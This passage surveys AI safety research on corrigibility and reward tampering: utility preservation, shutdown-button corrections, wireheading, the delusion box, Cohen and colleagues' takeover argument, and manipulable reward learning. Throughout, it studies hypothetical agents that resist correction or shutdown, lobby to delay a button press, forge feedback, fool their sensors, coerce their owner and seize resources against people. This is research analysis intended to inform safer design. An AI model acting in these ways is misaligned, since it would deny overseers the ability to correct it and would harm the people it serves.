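The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares these designs in its gridworld of rocks and diamonds. One number sets the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each diamond. Both numbers can be +1 or −1, and the agent can switch each one by stepping on a particular tile. Rocks initially earn +1, but if the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers so that diamonds earn +1 and rocks earn −1.

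A standard agent, which maximises the reward it receives, sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. The other two agents judge the future by their current reward function. The aware agent avoids both the user and the tiles, and collects rocks. The unaware agent also plans to collect rocks at first, but has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects its reward function on the way. It then collects diamonds as intended.

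The unaware agent succeeds here partly because its route takes it past the user. Nothing in its objective makes it look for a correction. It can also be time-inconsistent, since a late correction might lead it to remove rocks it had already pushed into the goal area. If the reward function had been correct at the start and the danger had been that an accident would change it, the aware agent would have been the safer design.

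The paper's general claims about these agents rely on three assumptions about the implemented reward function:

- It is private, so it cannot affect the state of the world except through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, so it tells the agent nothing about how the world will change.
- It is state-based, so the reward it assigns depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has at the time.

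Under all three assumptions, an aware agent can have no reason to influence its later reward function except to preserve it. An unaware agent has no reason to influence it if the function is private and state-based. This second result does not require the second assumption, because an unaware agent plans as if its later selves will never observe their new reward functions.

Together, these assumptions correspond to modification-independence in the 2016 paper. They can fail in practice. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an aware agent may make the change just to see that reaction.

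### When the protected goal is wrong

The main objection to utility preservation is that an agent will protect a bad goal as readily as a good one. Suppose the robot's designers mistakenly gave it the goal of making tea whether or not the owner wants it, and a technician is coming to install the right goal. Judged by the robot's current goal, keeping that goal is worth 1, and accepting the correction is worth 0.2 because the robot would then make tea only when the owner wanted it. An aware robot would therefore block the technician if doing so lowered its expected value by less than 0.8. The correction would raise the owner's expected value from 0.2 to 0.6.

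An agent is "corrigible" if it does not resist correction or shutdown. The 2016 paper acknowledges that realistic agents are not corrigible. These agents may also remove other features that their designers wanted. For example, random exploration usually reduces expected utility, so a realistic agent might rewrite itself to stop exploring.

An unaware robot would not resist the technician. It expects to go on making tea after the visit, so it assigns a value of 1 both to blocking the technician and to allowing the correction. If blocking reduced its expected utility even slightly, it would allow the correction.

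But this indifference has disadvantages. An unaware agent does not defend its goal against hackers or accidents. Everitt and Hutter consider a corrupted goal worse than most failures, because the agent may actively work against its original goal, whereas a broken agent usually just stops being useful. An unaware agent also has no reason to improve its own software, since it does not expect the improvement to affect its later actions. If it builds helper agents, correcting its own goal may leave theirs unchanged. It would also not resist a change that made it aware, after which it would resist being changed back.

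### Paying the agent not to resist

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tried to make an aware agent corrigible. He started from five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues had proposed in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should obey the button, should not prevent anyone from pressing it, and should not cause anyone to press it. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

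Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and knows exactly how its world works. It can build ten cars at each step. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. They will press the button after the sixth step, but the agent can build one car fewer and use the resources to lobby for an earlier or later press.

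The agent lobbied for a delay whenever lobbying had any effect. When one act of lobbying could delay the button press by two steps, the agent alternated between lobbying and building petrol cars, and nobody pressed the button during the simulation.

In one set of runs, Holtman found that he could stop the lobbying by increasing the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. A reward of 2.5 made the agent lobby for an earlier press instead. Designers would therefore have to find the right number in advance. Building on work by Stuart Armstrong, Holtman made the agent calculate the adjustment itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives a single extra reward of

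V(old reward function) − V(new reward function),

where each term is the value the agent would expect if it pursued that function from then on. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. With this correction, it stopped lobbying at every strength of lobbying that Holtman tested.

Because the agent is aware, it also protects the correction term. Holtman let it change the reward for electric cars before the button press. The agent was indifferent to an increase from 1 to 1.5, since petrol cars would still be the better choice, but it refused an increase to 2, which might have led it to build electric cars. This matches Theorem 16, which allows only changes that leave the agent's choices just as good by its original standard.

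The protection fails if something in the environment rewards the agent for changing its goal. In another simulation, a magical cat offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted the correction term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then began to lobby. This bribe breaks modification-independence because the self-modification produces the cars. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, which raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. However, a large penalty could make an agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely events such as meteorite strikes, and would also make it easier to blackmail.

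Holtman's proof of corrigibility excludes such cases. It requires that one of the agent's best actions always leaves the reward function intact, and that neither the physical world nor the rewards depend on which reward function the agent has stored. (A more complex version of the design does not need the condition on the physical world.)

The correction also has side effects. Before the press, the agent invests as if nobody will ever press the button. In one run, it improved its petrol assembly line at the sixth step and never used the improvement. It also failed to protect the equipment it would need for making electric cars, so Holtman added another penalty to prevent this. Even then, the agent had no incentive to ensure that a helper building only petrol engines could be stopped, because its rewards counted only complete cars. For such helpers, Holtman relies on the expectation that an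 advanced agent would usually want to keep control of what it builds.

### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utility functions. In order of priority, they reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights chosen so that success at the task cannot compensate for a safety failure.

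Nayebi motivates this design with a proof that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions across a class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down or replace all its later rewards with a larger constant, and its reward function gives positive scores to some disasters. Agents that maximise the rewards they receive have an incentive to make this replacement, as in Theorem 14. A realistic agent would not want the replacement, but it would still resist shutdown whenever it expected more value from continuing.

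In Nayebi's one-round game, the assistant can act immediately and disable the off switch, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. The highest-priority function gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative. Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working, which follows fairly directly from the weights. Nayebi acknowledges that it is harder to measure qualities such as truthfulness and low impact accurately in a real system.

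Nayebi extends the result to games with many steps, and limits the probability of failure when the agent has learned the five functions imperfectly. But the extension requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum utility. The smallest margin is at most the weight on avoiding large effects, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition therefore requires γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1/8, so γ must be below 1/9. With such a discount factor, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1.3 per cent of an immediate one. An agent that discounts the future this heavily has few reasons to resist correction.

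The extended result also assumes that every agent the assistant creates inherits the same five functions. Nayebi proves that if an attacker can overwrite these functions, no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the altered agent will ever violate the conditions. The proof constructs an agent that violates them exactly when a given computer program halts, so a general test for violations would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps is still feasible.

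## Corrupting the reward signal or the observations

An agent can cheat without changing its utility function, as the chess agent would if it made its program report false wins. Researchers often call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre. Everitt and colleagues note that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

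### Where an agent can interfere

Suppose the household robot already knows that its owner wants tea. A camera photographs the table, and a program scores each image 1 if it shows a cup of tea and 0 if not. The robot receives this score as its reward. The state of the world (whether there is tea) determines the observation (the image), and the reward function (the program) turns the observation into the reward signal (the number). The designers want the robot to change the state by making tea, but it could also get a reward of 1 by taping a photograph of a cup of tea over the lens, rewriting the program or overwriting the number.

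Everitt and Hutter give hypothetical examples of each kind of interference. An automated system administrator discovers that a variable in the computer's memory always matches its reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update to install a reward function that always returns the maximum. A surveillance agent is rewarded when it sees little crime, so it short-circuits its cameras. A cleaning robot could feed its reward function misleading observations without damaging anything, by pointing its sensors at a clean part of the room.

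Tampering is different from exploiting a badly chosen reward function. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent that was meant to win a boat race learned to score more by going in circles and hitting the same targets. This was not tampering, because the reward function gave points for hitting those targets. Remedies for tampering would not correct a badly chosen reward function.

### Received rewards and simulated futures

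What the robot gains by interfering depends on whether it maximises the signals it receives or uses current-reward-function optimisation. With current-reward-function optimisation, it predicts the images the camera will produce and scores them with its present reward program.

| What the robot does | What the camera shows | Score per step, by received signal | Score per step, by present reward function |
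|---|---|---|---|
| Makes tea | Real tea | 1 | 1 |
| Tapes a photograph over the lens | Photograph of tea | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the program always return 1 | Empty table | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrites the number with 1 | Empty table | 1 | 0 |

A robot that plans with its current reward function ignores later reward functions and reward signals, and it cannot change the function it has already used to make its plan. It can therefore gain by tampering with the observation, but not with the reward function or the reward signal.

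Everitt and Hutter support this comparison with two theorems, which assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They first prove that any history in which every reward signal is 1 is optimal for an agent that maximises received signals, whatever combination of corruption produced it (Theorem 19). This follows because no discounted sum of rewards can be higher than one in which every reward is 1.

The theorem holds even if the original reward function punishes corruption. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 per step by honest work and has a discount factor of 0.9, so honest work is worth 6 in total. If it instead spends one step rewriting the program, receives 0 for that step as punishment and then receives 1 per step forever, the total is 9. Five steps of punishment would deter the robot, but the original function can impose only one before it is replaced.

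Some agents may have no way to bring about a history of perfect rewards, so Theorem 19 does not show that every such agent will tamper. Punishment could still deter an agent that can tamper only briefly or expects people to restore the old function. But Everitt and Hutter reject punishment as a strategy for agents with a "high ability to cause corruption".

By Theorem 20, if an agent optimises its current reward function, a history of perfect reward signals is optimal only if that function would also give 1 at every step. An optimal history of this kind therefore cannot contain any type of corruption that lowers the score the current reward function gives to a history.

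Punishment can work for this agent, because it plans with the function that contains the punishment. But the designers have to anticipate each way of corrupting the observations, and the function has to take the agent's actions into account, because a program that looks only at images can't distinguish a photograph of tea from real tea. Everitt and Hutter expect it to be hard to write a function that punishes every kind of corruption.

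Having a person give the reward instead of the program does not solve the problem for an agent that maximises the signals it receives. Everitt and Hutter imagine a household robot whose owner gives it reward through a remote control that works only with the owner's fingerprint. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward.

A very capable agent might also build new sensors and limbs, then use them to control what its original camera sees. The idealised Bayesian agent does not consider plans that rely on these additions, because it searches only through policies that map its original observations to its original actions. Everitt and Hutter call this restriction action-observation grounding, and leave open how to ensure it in a practical system. A grounded agent could still use its original actions to cover its original camera.

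### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that can control everything they observe. In the paper's model, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent sends the box a program that can change the next observation before the agent receives it. The box initially leaves observations unchanged. The agent does not know about the box from the start, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to think that the box probably exists.

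The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and programs the box to make this reward 1. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will do so by the time it assigns the box a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box. If r is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. This threshold is deliberately cautious because Ring and Orseau assume that the agent could earn a perfect reward if there were no box.

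The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step of delay. It programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If this takes three steps and reaching the goal honestly takes ten, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box existing. This agent always judges the future by the same function of its observations, so keeping a fixed goal does not prevent self-deception. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent it either.

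The prediction-seeking agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes the box produce an easily predictable sequence and no longer sees the real world. The goal-seeking agent also has to replace what it sees, but the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to get observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible. The agent writes the program for the box, so it learns nothing new about the outside world from the output and has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They describe their results as "statements" and "arguments" because they don't have rigorous proofs for all of them.

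They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. But an agent whose only goal is to learn has no particular reason to do useful tasks for people. Hibbard objects that this agent's utility function is very specialised, and looks for a solution that works for agents with many different goals.

An agent that uses the box may still care about what happens outside it. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that makes the box return 0 forever. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as its program survives. Its best policy is that of an agent whose only goal is survival, so it has a reason to look for threats.

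### Basing utility on a learned model

Hibbard's solution is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns a model from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from the state it infers using that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than about what he sees. He would therefore avoid a delusion that gave him a false picture of them.

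He demonstrates the idea in a small world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each of which is either true or false. At each step:

- *r* takes the previous value of *s*;
- *v* takes the previous value of *r*;
- *s* becomes true if *r* and *v* previously had different values and false if they had the same value, except that with probability 0.01 it takes the opposite value.

The agent can observe *s* and *v* but not *r*. It earns 1 at each step where it guesses *r* correctly. It can also turn on a simple delusion box, which replaces the observed values of *s* and *v* with values the agent chooses.

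Since the agent has to learn its model, the designer cannot refer to *r* by name. The utility function instead refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent matches this description to a variable in the model it learns. The utility of a guess is the model's probability that the guess is right.

An agent that watches *s* can be certain of *r* one step later. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer see the occasional random changes to *s*, and under these rules its guesses would be right only about 72 per cent of the time after 70 steps. The agent knows that the box produces the false values, so they do not improve its estimates. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will leave the box off.

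In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see directly. The variable takes a new random value every four steps. An agent that watches it can expect to be right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if it uses the delusion box. If the designer had defined utility by what the agent sees, the agent could have forged a match at every step and scored 100 per cent.

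Hibbard acknowledges that these are only examples and don't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deceiving themselves. Both examples depend on chance events that make it worthwhile to keep watching. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from further observation, so the argument would give it no reason to avoid the box.

The designer also has to know enough about the world to write a description that picks out the right thing in the agent's model. An inaccurate model can cause simpler accidents than wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer and tries to dry their hair with it.

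### Rewards based on histories and beliefs

Everitt and colleagues examine observation tampering in another version of their gridworld. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Each step onto a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view. The agent can get the highest reward by adding four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

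A history-based reward function takes the full record of actions and observations as input, so the reward can depend on exactly what the agent has done. In the gridworld, it could give a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which puts the real diamond in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues show that such a reward function exists for any task that some deterministic policy can perform reliably. But a designer who already knew this policy could program the agent to follow it. A more useful function would reward success however the agent achieved it, but this is hard to design if the agent can change how its observations relate to the world. An agent that maximises received signals could also replace a history-based function, so the design still needs something like current-reward-function optimisation.

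A belief-based reward function extends Hibbard's idea by scoring the agent's belief state, a summary of what the agent has inferred from its history. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can remember doing so and still believe that the goal area is empty, so the reward function can give it no reward.

This works only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. One predictive model might represent 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept its reward function, the function could start to reward the opposite behaviour. Either ordinary further training or deliberate tampering might cause such a mismatch. A self-corruption aware agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, or to change its reward function to match a new one. An unaware agent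 has no reason to influence the model if its reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The belief state must also contain the facts that matter for the task. If the agent learns its model by predicting observations, the model need not track the real diamonds unless they could affect something the agent might see later. In the gridworld they could, because trying to add a fifth fake diamond clears all the fakes from the agent's view.

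Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason not to corrupt its observations if it needs them to plan. That reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, because the agent can then corrupt the reward function's input without corrupting the observations it plans with.

### The argument that advanced agents would tamper

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes can never fully distinguish a message about its goal from what the message refers to. For example, if people give it a large reward because they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them.

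In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter illustrate the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The agent sees this number through a camera and receives it as a reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it concludes that it should control what the camera records. The box's number is always accurate, so better measurement would not prevent this.

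The argument assumes that the agent will think of both explanations. A simple program might have no concept of its own camera, but this is less likely for an agent that understands the world well enough to plan in it. The argument also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward, and training may not produce such an agent. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers this objection.

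Cohen and Hutter also assume that the agent has no strong initial preference for the explanation its designers intended. Designers could try to build one in, as Hibbard does when he ties utility to a particular part of the agent's model. The agent could then treat the reward as a report about the box and dismiss the number on the paper as false. But Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the alternative explanation, that people wanted the reward itself. The designers would therefore have to give the agent the right preference from the start.

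The agent must also be rational enough to test the two explanations, and the test must sacrifice little reward. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 per step from honest work, has a discount factor of 0.9, and would receive 1 per step forever if it controlled the camera and the camera was what mattered. If the test loses 0.01 of reward, it is worth doing when the camera explanation has a probability above about 1 in 400. If it loses a full step's reward of 0.6, the probability has to be above 13 per cent. Losing more reward to the test can therefore protect an agent that already leans towards the intended explanation, but even a small doubt is dangerous when the loss is small. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* suggests that an agent would probably give both explanations equal weight if testing them meant losing a lot of reward.

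Another assumption is that the agent can intervene. Cohen and colleagues think it probably can if it has a rich enough range of actions and nobody can find a theoretical reason why it couldn't. Towards AI notes that this does not apply to simple systems with restricted actions. However, it can be hard to tell how restricted a system is. For example, Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of ordinary moves. They also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents become more capable.

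The prediction of catastrophe holds only if the agent can gain enough power to defeat people in a direct conflict. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference, until people had none left to live on. But the extra protection might be worth very little once the camera was nearly safe. If a conflict with people carried even a modest risk of defeat, the agent could do better by leaving them alone. The argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that is almost certain to win than for one that is only somewhat more capable than people.

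University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen asking whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches and have concerns about all of them. A myopic agent considers only rewards in the near future, so it gains little from a long effort to secure its camera. An imitation learner copies people instead of maximising reward. A quantiliser chooses at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of seeking the best one, and a risk-averse agent avoids plans that might turn out badly.

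In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen says that people use reinforcement learning when they want a system to pursue a long-term goal without just imitating a human. Making an agent myopic or training it to imitate humans therefore loses much of what makes reinforcement learning useful. The fifth approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal from how people behave. The agent can still plan for the long term, and the method needs no reward signal that the agent could seize, but the agent may be able to influence the behaviour it learns from.

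## Planning while the reward function is still being learned

An agent that learns its goal from people has only an estimate of that goal, and it can expect the estimate to change. It therefore needs to choose which estimate to use when it evaluates a possible future. It can use its current estimate, which Everitt and Hutter call a stationary reward function, or the one it expects to have by then, which they call a dynamic reward function.

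Let RP stand for the reward predictor. At time t, the agent scores step k of a simulated future as follows:

- stationary: RP(ao₁…aoₖ | d₁…dₜ₋₁);
- dynamic: RP(ao₁…aoₖ | d₁…dₖ).

Here ao₁…aoₖ are the actions and observations up to step k, and each d is the feedback data from one step. The data from step t onwards have not arrived, so the agent must predict them. The stationary function does not use the predicted data, while the dynamic function uses them as if they had already arrived.

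Suppose the household robot's reward predictor believes every message it receives, including forged ones. The robot then values its three options like this:

| What the robot does | Stationary, aware | Stationary, unaware | Dynamic | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Asks | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Forges "tea" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

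### Judging by today's estimate

Today the robot estimates that tea is worth 0.2 and coffee 0.4. With a stationary reward function, it uses these estimates to score whichever drink it makes later.

A self-corruption aware robot predicts that an answer will change its choice of drink. If it blocks the answer, it will make coffee, worth 0.4. If it asks, it will hear "tea" with probability 0.2 and make tea, so asking is worth 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it forges the answer, it will always make tea, worth 0.2. The robot therefore prefers not to learn what its owner wants, and would give up as much as 0.04 in value to avoid finding out. It undervalues asking because its calculation ignores the fact that it would make tea only when the owner wants tea.

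An agent can stop its reward predictor from learning by corrupting it, or by incapacitating the people who provide the data. Either way, its reward function can no longer improve. Everitt and Hutter call the incentive to do this "worrying" and conclude that only unaware agents should use stationary reward functions.

An unaware robot plans to make coffee whatever it hears, so it values all three options at 0.4. But if it hears "tea", its estimates change to 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, and it makes tea. This breaks time consistency, because the robot no longer has the utility function it planned with. Here the inconsistency helps the owner, who gets an expected value of 0.6 instead of 0.4. But it can also be harmful, and Everitt and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who keeps making dentist's appointments and cancelling them at the last moment. The problem may be smaller if the estimate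 changes only slightly from one step to the next.

An unaware agent with a stationary reward function has no direct data corruption incentive (Theorem 26). The test for this incentive compares two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, but different feedback data. The agent gives both policies the same value because its formula for valuing them does not include the new data. The theorem does not cover aware agents, whose later actions depend on those data.

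The unaware agent still has no reason to seek feedback. If asking carried any penalty, the robot would not ask. The agent also fails to anticipate correction. Everitt and Hutter imagine an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but whose reward predictor does not yet reflect this. The agent steals anyway and stops only when people notice and correct the predictor.

If the feedback is just a number and the agent accidentally raises it, the predictor may count the accident as good behaviour and so encourage the agent to repeat it. Theorem 26 does not exclude this indirect incentive to corrupt the data. The agent also has the general weaknesses of unaware agents, such as failing to protect its goal from hackers.

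### Judging by a later estimate

A dynamic reward function restores time consistency. It scores each step by a fixed rule that takes the whole history as input, including the feedback, so the agent has the same utility function throughout. An aware agent can protect this utility function without resisting feedback, because the function already specifies how to respond to it.

However, the robot can now raise its score by choosing what data the predictor will receive. After a forged "tea", the credulous predictor gives the robot a reward of 1 for making tea. Forging is therefore worth 1 to the robot and asking is worth only 0.6, although forging is worth just 0.2 to the owner. The robot is still time-consistent, because it makes tea as planned after forging the answer.

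Everitt and Hutter prove that a direct incentive of this kind can exist, using a lookup-table predictor that stores the reward reported for each history and returns it on request. In their example, every true reward is below 1/2, so an honest policy is worth less than 1/(2(1 − γ)). A policy that always enters a reward of 1 for the current history is worth 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the honest policy is worth less than 5 and the other policy is worth 10.

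They also describe an imaginary city, AItopia, whose residents send feedback to a governing AI through a website. The AI discovers that it can submit feedback itself and approves all its own actions, including the approvals themselves. An agent can also mislead a predictor without forging feedback. For example, a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils could ask its supervisor a leading question that is likely to get the answer "paper clips".

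An integrated Bayesian agent uses a dynamic reward function, but if it forges a message, it takes into account that it produced the message itself. This removes the direct incentive to forge.

### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described both problems. Motivated value selection occurs when an agent manipulates the process that determines its future values. Armstrong's example, "Cake or Death", comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which it should value before it acts.

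In the naive version, the agent judges its later actions by its present values, so a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to produce either, for an average score of 1. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5. It therefore doesn't ask, for the same reason that the aware robot blocks its owner's answer.

In the sophisticated version, the agent judges its later actions by its later values, but has worked out that people will answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values remain evenly divided and three deaths are still worth 1.5. Knowing what the answer will be does not affect its values until it hears the answer. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have been eager to ask, even if asking meant giving up some reward.

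A Bayesian agent cannot expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Its current probability for a claim equals the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, called "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and action a,

E[later probability that u is correct | a] = present probability that u is correct.

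This rule still lets the agent learn. An honest answer may move the robot's probability for tea from 0.2 to 0 or 1, but the average remains 0.2. Forging breaks the rule because it always moves the probability to 1.

The rule does not prevent every kind of manipulation. Suppose an agent is unsure whether it should make cakes or something else. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, but will only find out which is easier just before it acts. While it considers both options equally likely to be right, it expects to make three of the easier thing and score 1.5. If it learns that the harder option is right, it will make one of that and score 1, so it has a reason to avoid learning this. The rule permits this avoidance because the average probability that cakes are right stays at 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule by requiring it to hold conditional on any fact,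 such as "cakes are easier". Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that obeys the stronger rule, or whether the rule is too strict.

Armstrong's other proposal is to compensate the agent for any change to its utility function. Holtman's correction for the button in the car factory is based on the same idea. Because such an agent plans as if the change will never happen, it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. It may also have no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

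### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, developed a general theory of these problems. They define a learning process as a rule that gives a probability for each reward function R after every complete history h. The agent judges a policy by the reward function it will have learned by the end:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R(h), summed over histories h and reward functions R.

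A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is, and the agent learns about R only by finding out which environment it is in. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments μ.

A process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the history, the average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

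For example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. A banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. What kind of learning this is depends on what the child believes about the parents:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
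- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable. The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence the result, because the choice of parent settles the matter whenever the parents disagree.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

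In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests that uninfluenceability is like requiring that the data have no effect on the reward function in any individual case, while unriggability is like requiring only that they have no effect on average.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent's expected future probabilities for the possible environments equal its current ones. But an agent can manipulate an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and normally earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Whether or not it does, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the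 rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Theorem 4 shows that any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same predictions and the same optimal behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. The counterpart may involve strange goals. In the example with four equally likely combinations, let B and D be the banker and doctor reward functions. The counterpart assigns 1.5B − 0.5D to the environment where both parents say "banker", and 0.5B + 0.5D to those where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the two reward functions average to B, as in the original process. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent is learning the goal its designers intended.

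*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that the counterpart remains uninfluenceable when the agent gets extra information, but the original process may become riggable. If the child overhears what each parent will say and the answers differ, the child can again choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

### Giving up reward to steer the learning

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose a policy that is certain to be worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Suppose a child learns which career to value by asking one parent. The mother always says "banker", the father always says "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking the father would give 10 by the banker function and 1 by the doctor function, while asking the mother would give 9 and 0. The child asks the mother because it scores each choice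 by the reward function it would learn from that parent, which gives 9 for the mother and 1 for the father.

The robot can make the same mistake. Suppose forging a message lowers its reward by 0.1. If the robot blocked the answer and made tea, it would earn 1 if the owner wanted tea and 0 if they wanted coffee. If it forged the message first, it would earn 0.9 or −0.1 instead. The robot still prefers to forge the message, because it expects its predictor to give a net reward of 0.9 afterwards, compared with 0.2 for making tea without a message.

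Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way (Proposition 6). They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when such a sacrifice would be optimal after some relabelling of its reward functions (Theorem 7). The relabelling replaces each reward function with another but preserves weighted averages. The best policy for a riggable process may therefore make no such sacrifice under the present reward functions.

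The experimenters also used Q-learning, a standard model-free method, to train agents in a small gridworld based on the parents example. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the agents could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct.

When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother before collecting the money. It received a reward of 9.5, but would have received 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This was worth 4.9 by its own undecided reward function, but the correct reward was −0.1. It could have earned 0.9 by going straight to the stethoscope.

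In the unriggable case, where all four combinations were equally likely, the agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 but earned an average of 2.45 by the correct standard. Asking the mother would have earned 5.0.

Uninfluenceable learning remains hard to build despite these results. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Even learning by asking a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". *Learning and manipulating learning* points out that an agent may be able to manipulate its learning even if it starts with a prior and updates on evidence, as the credulous robot does.

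### When the person's wishes can change

Uninfluenceable learning also assumes that the agent is learning a fixed fact. That assumption fails if the robot persuades its owner to like tea. The owner's answer would then be true, and making tea would be worth 1 by the owner's new wishes but only 0.2 by their original ones.

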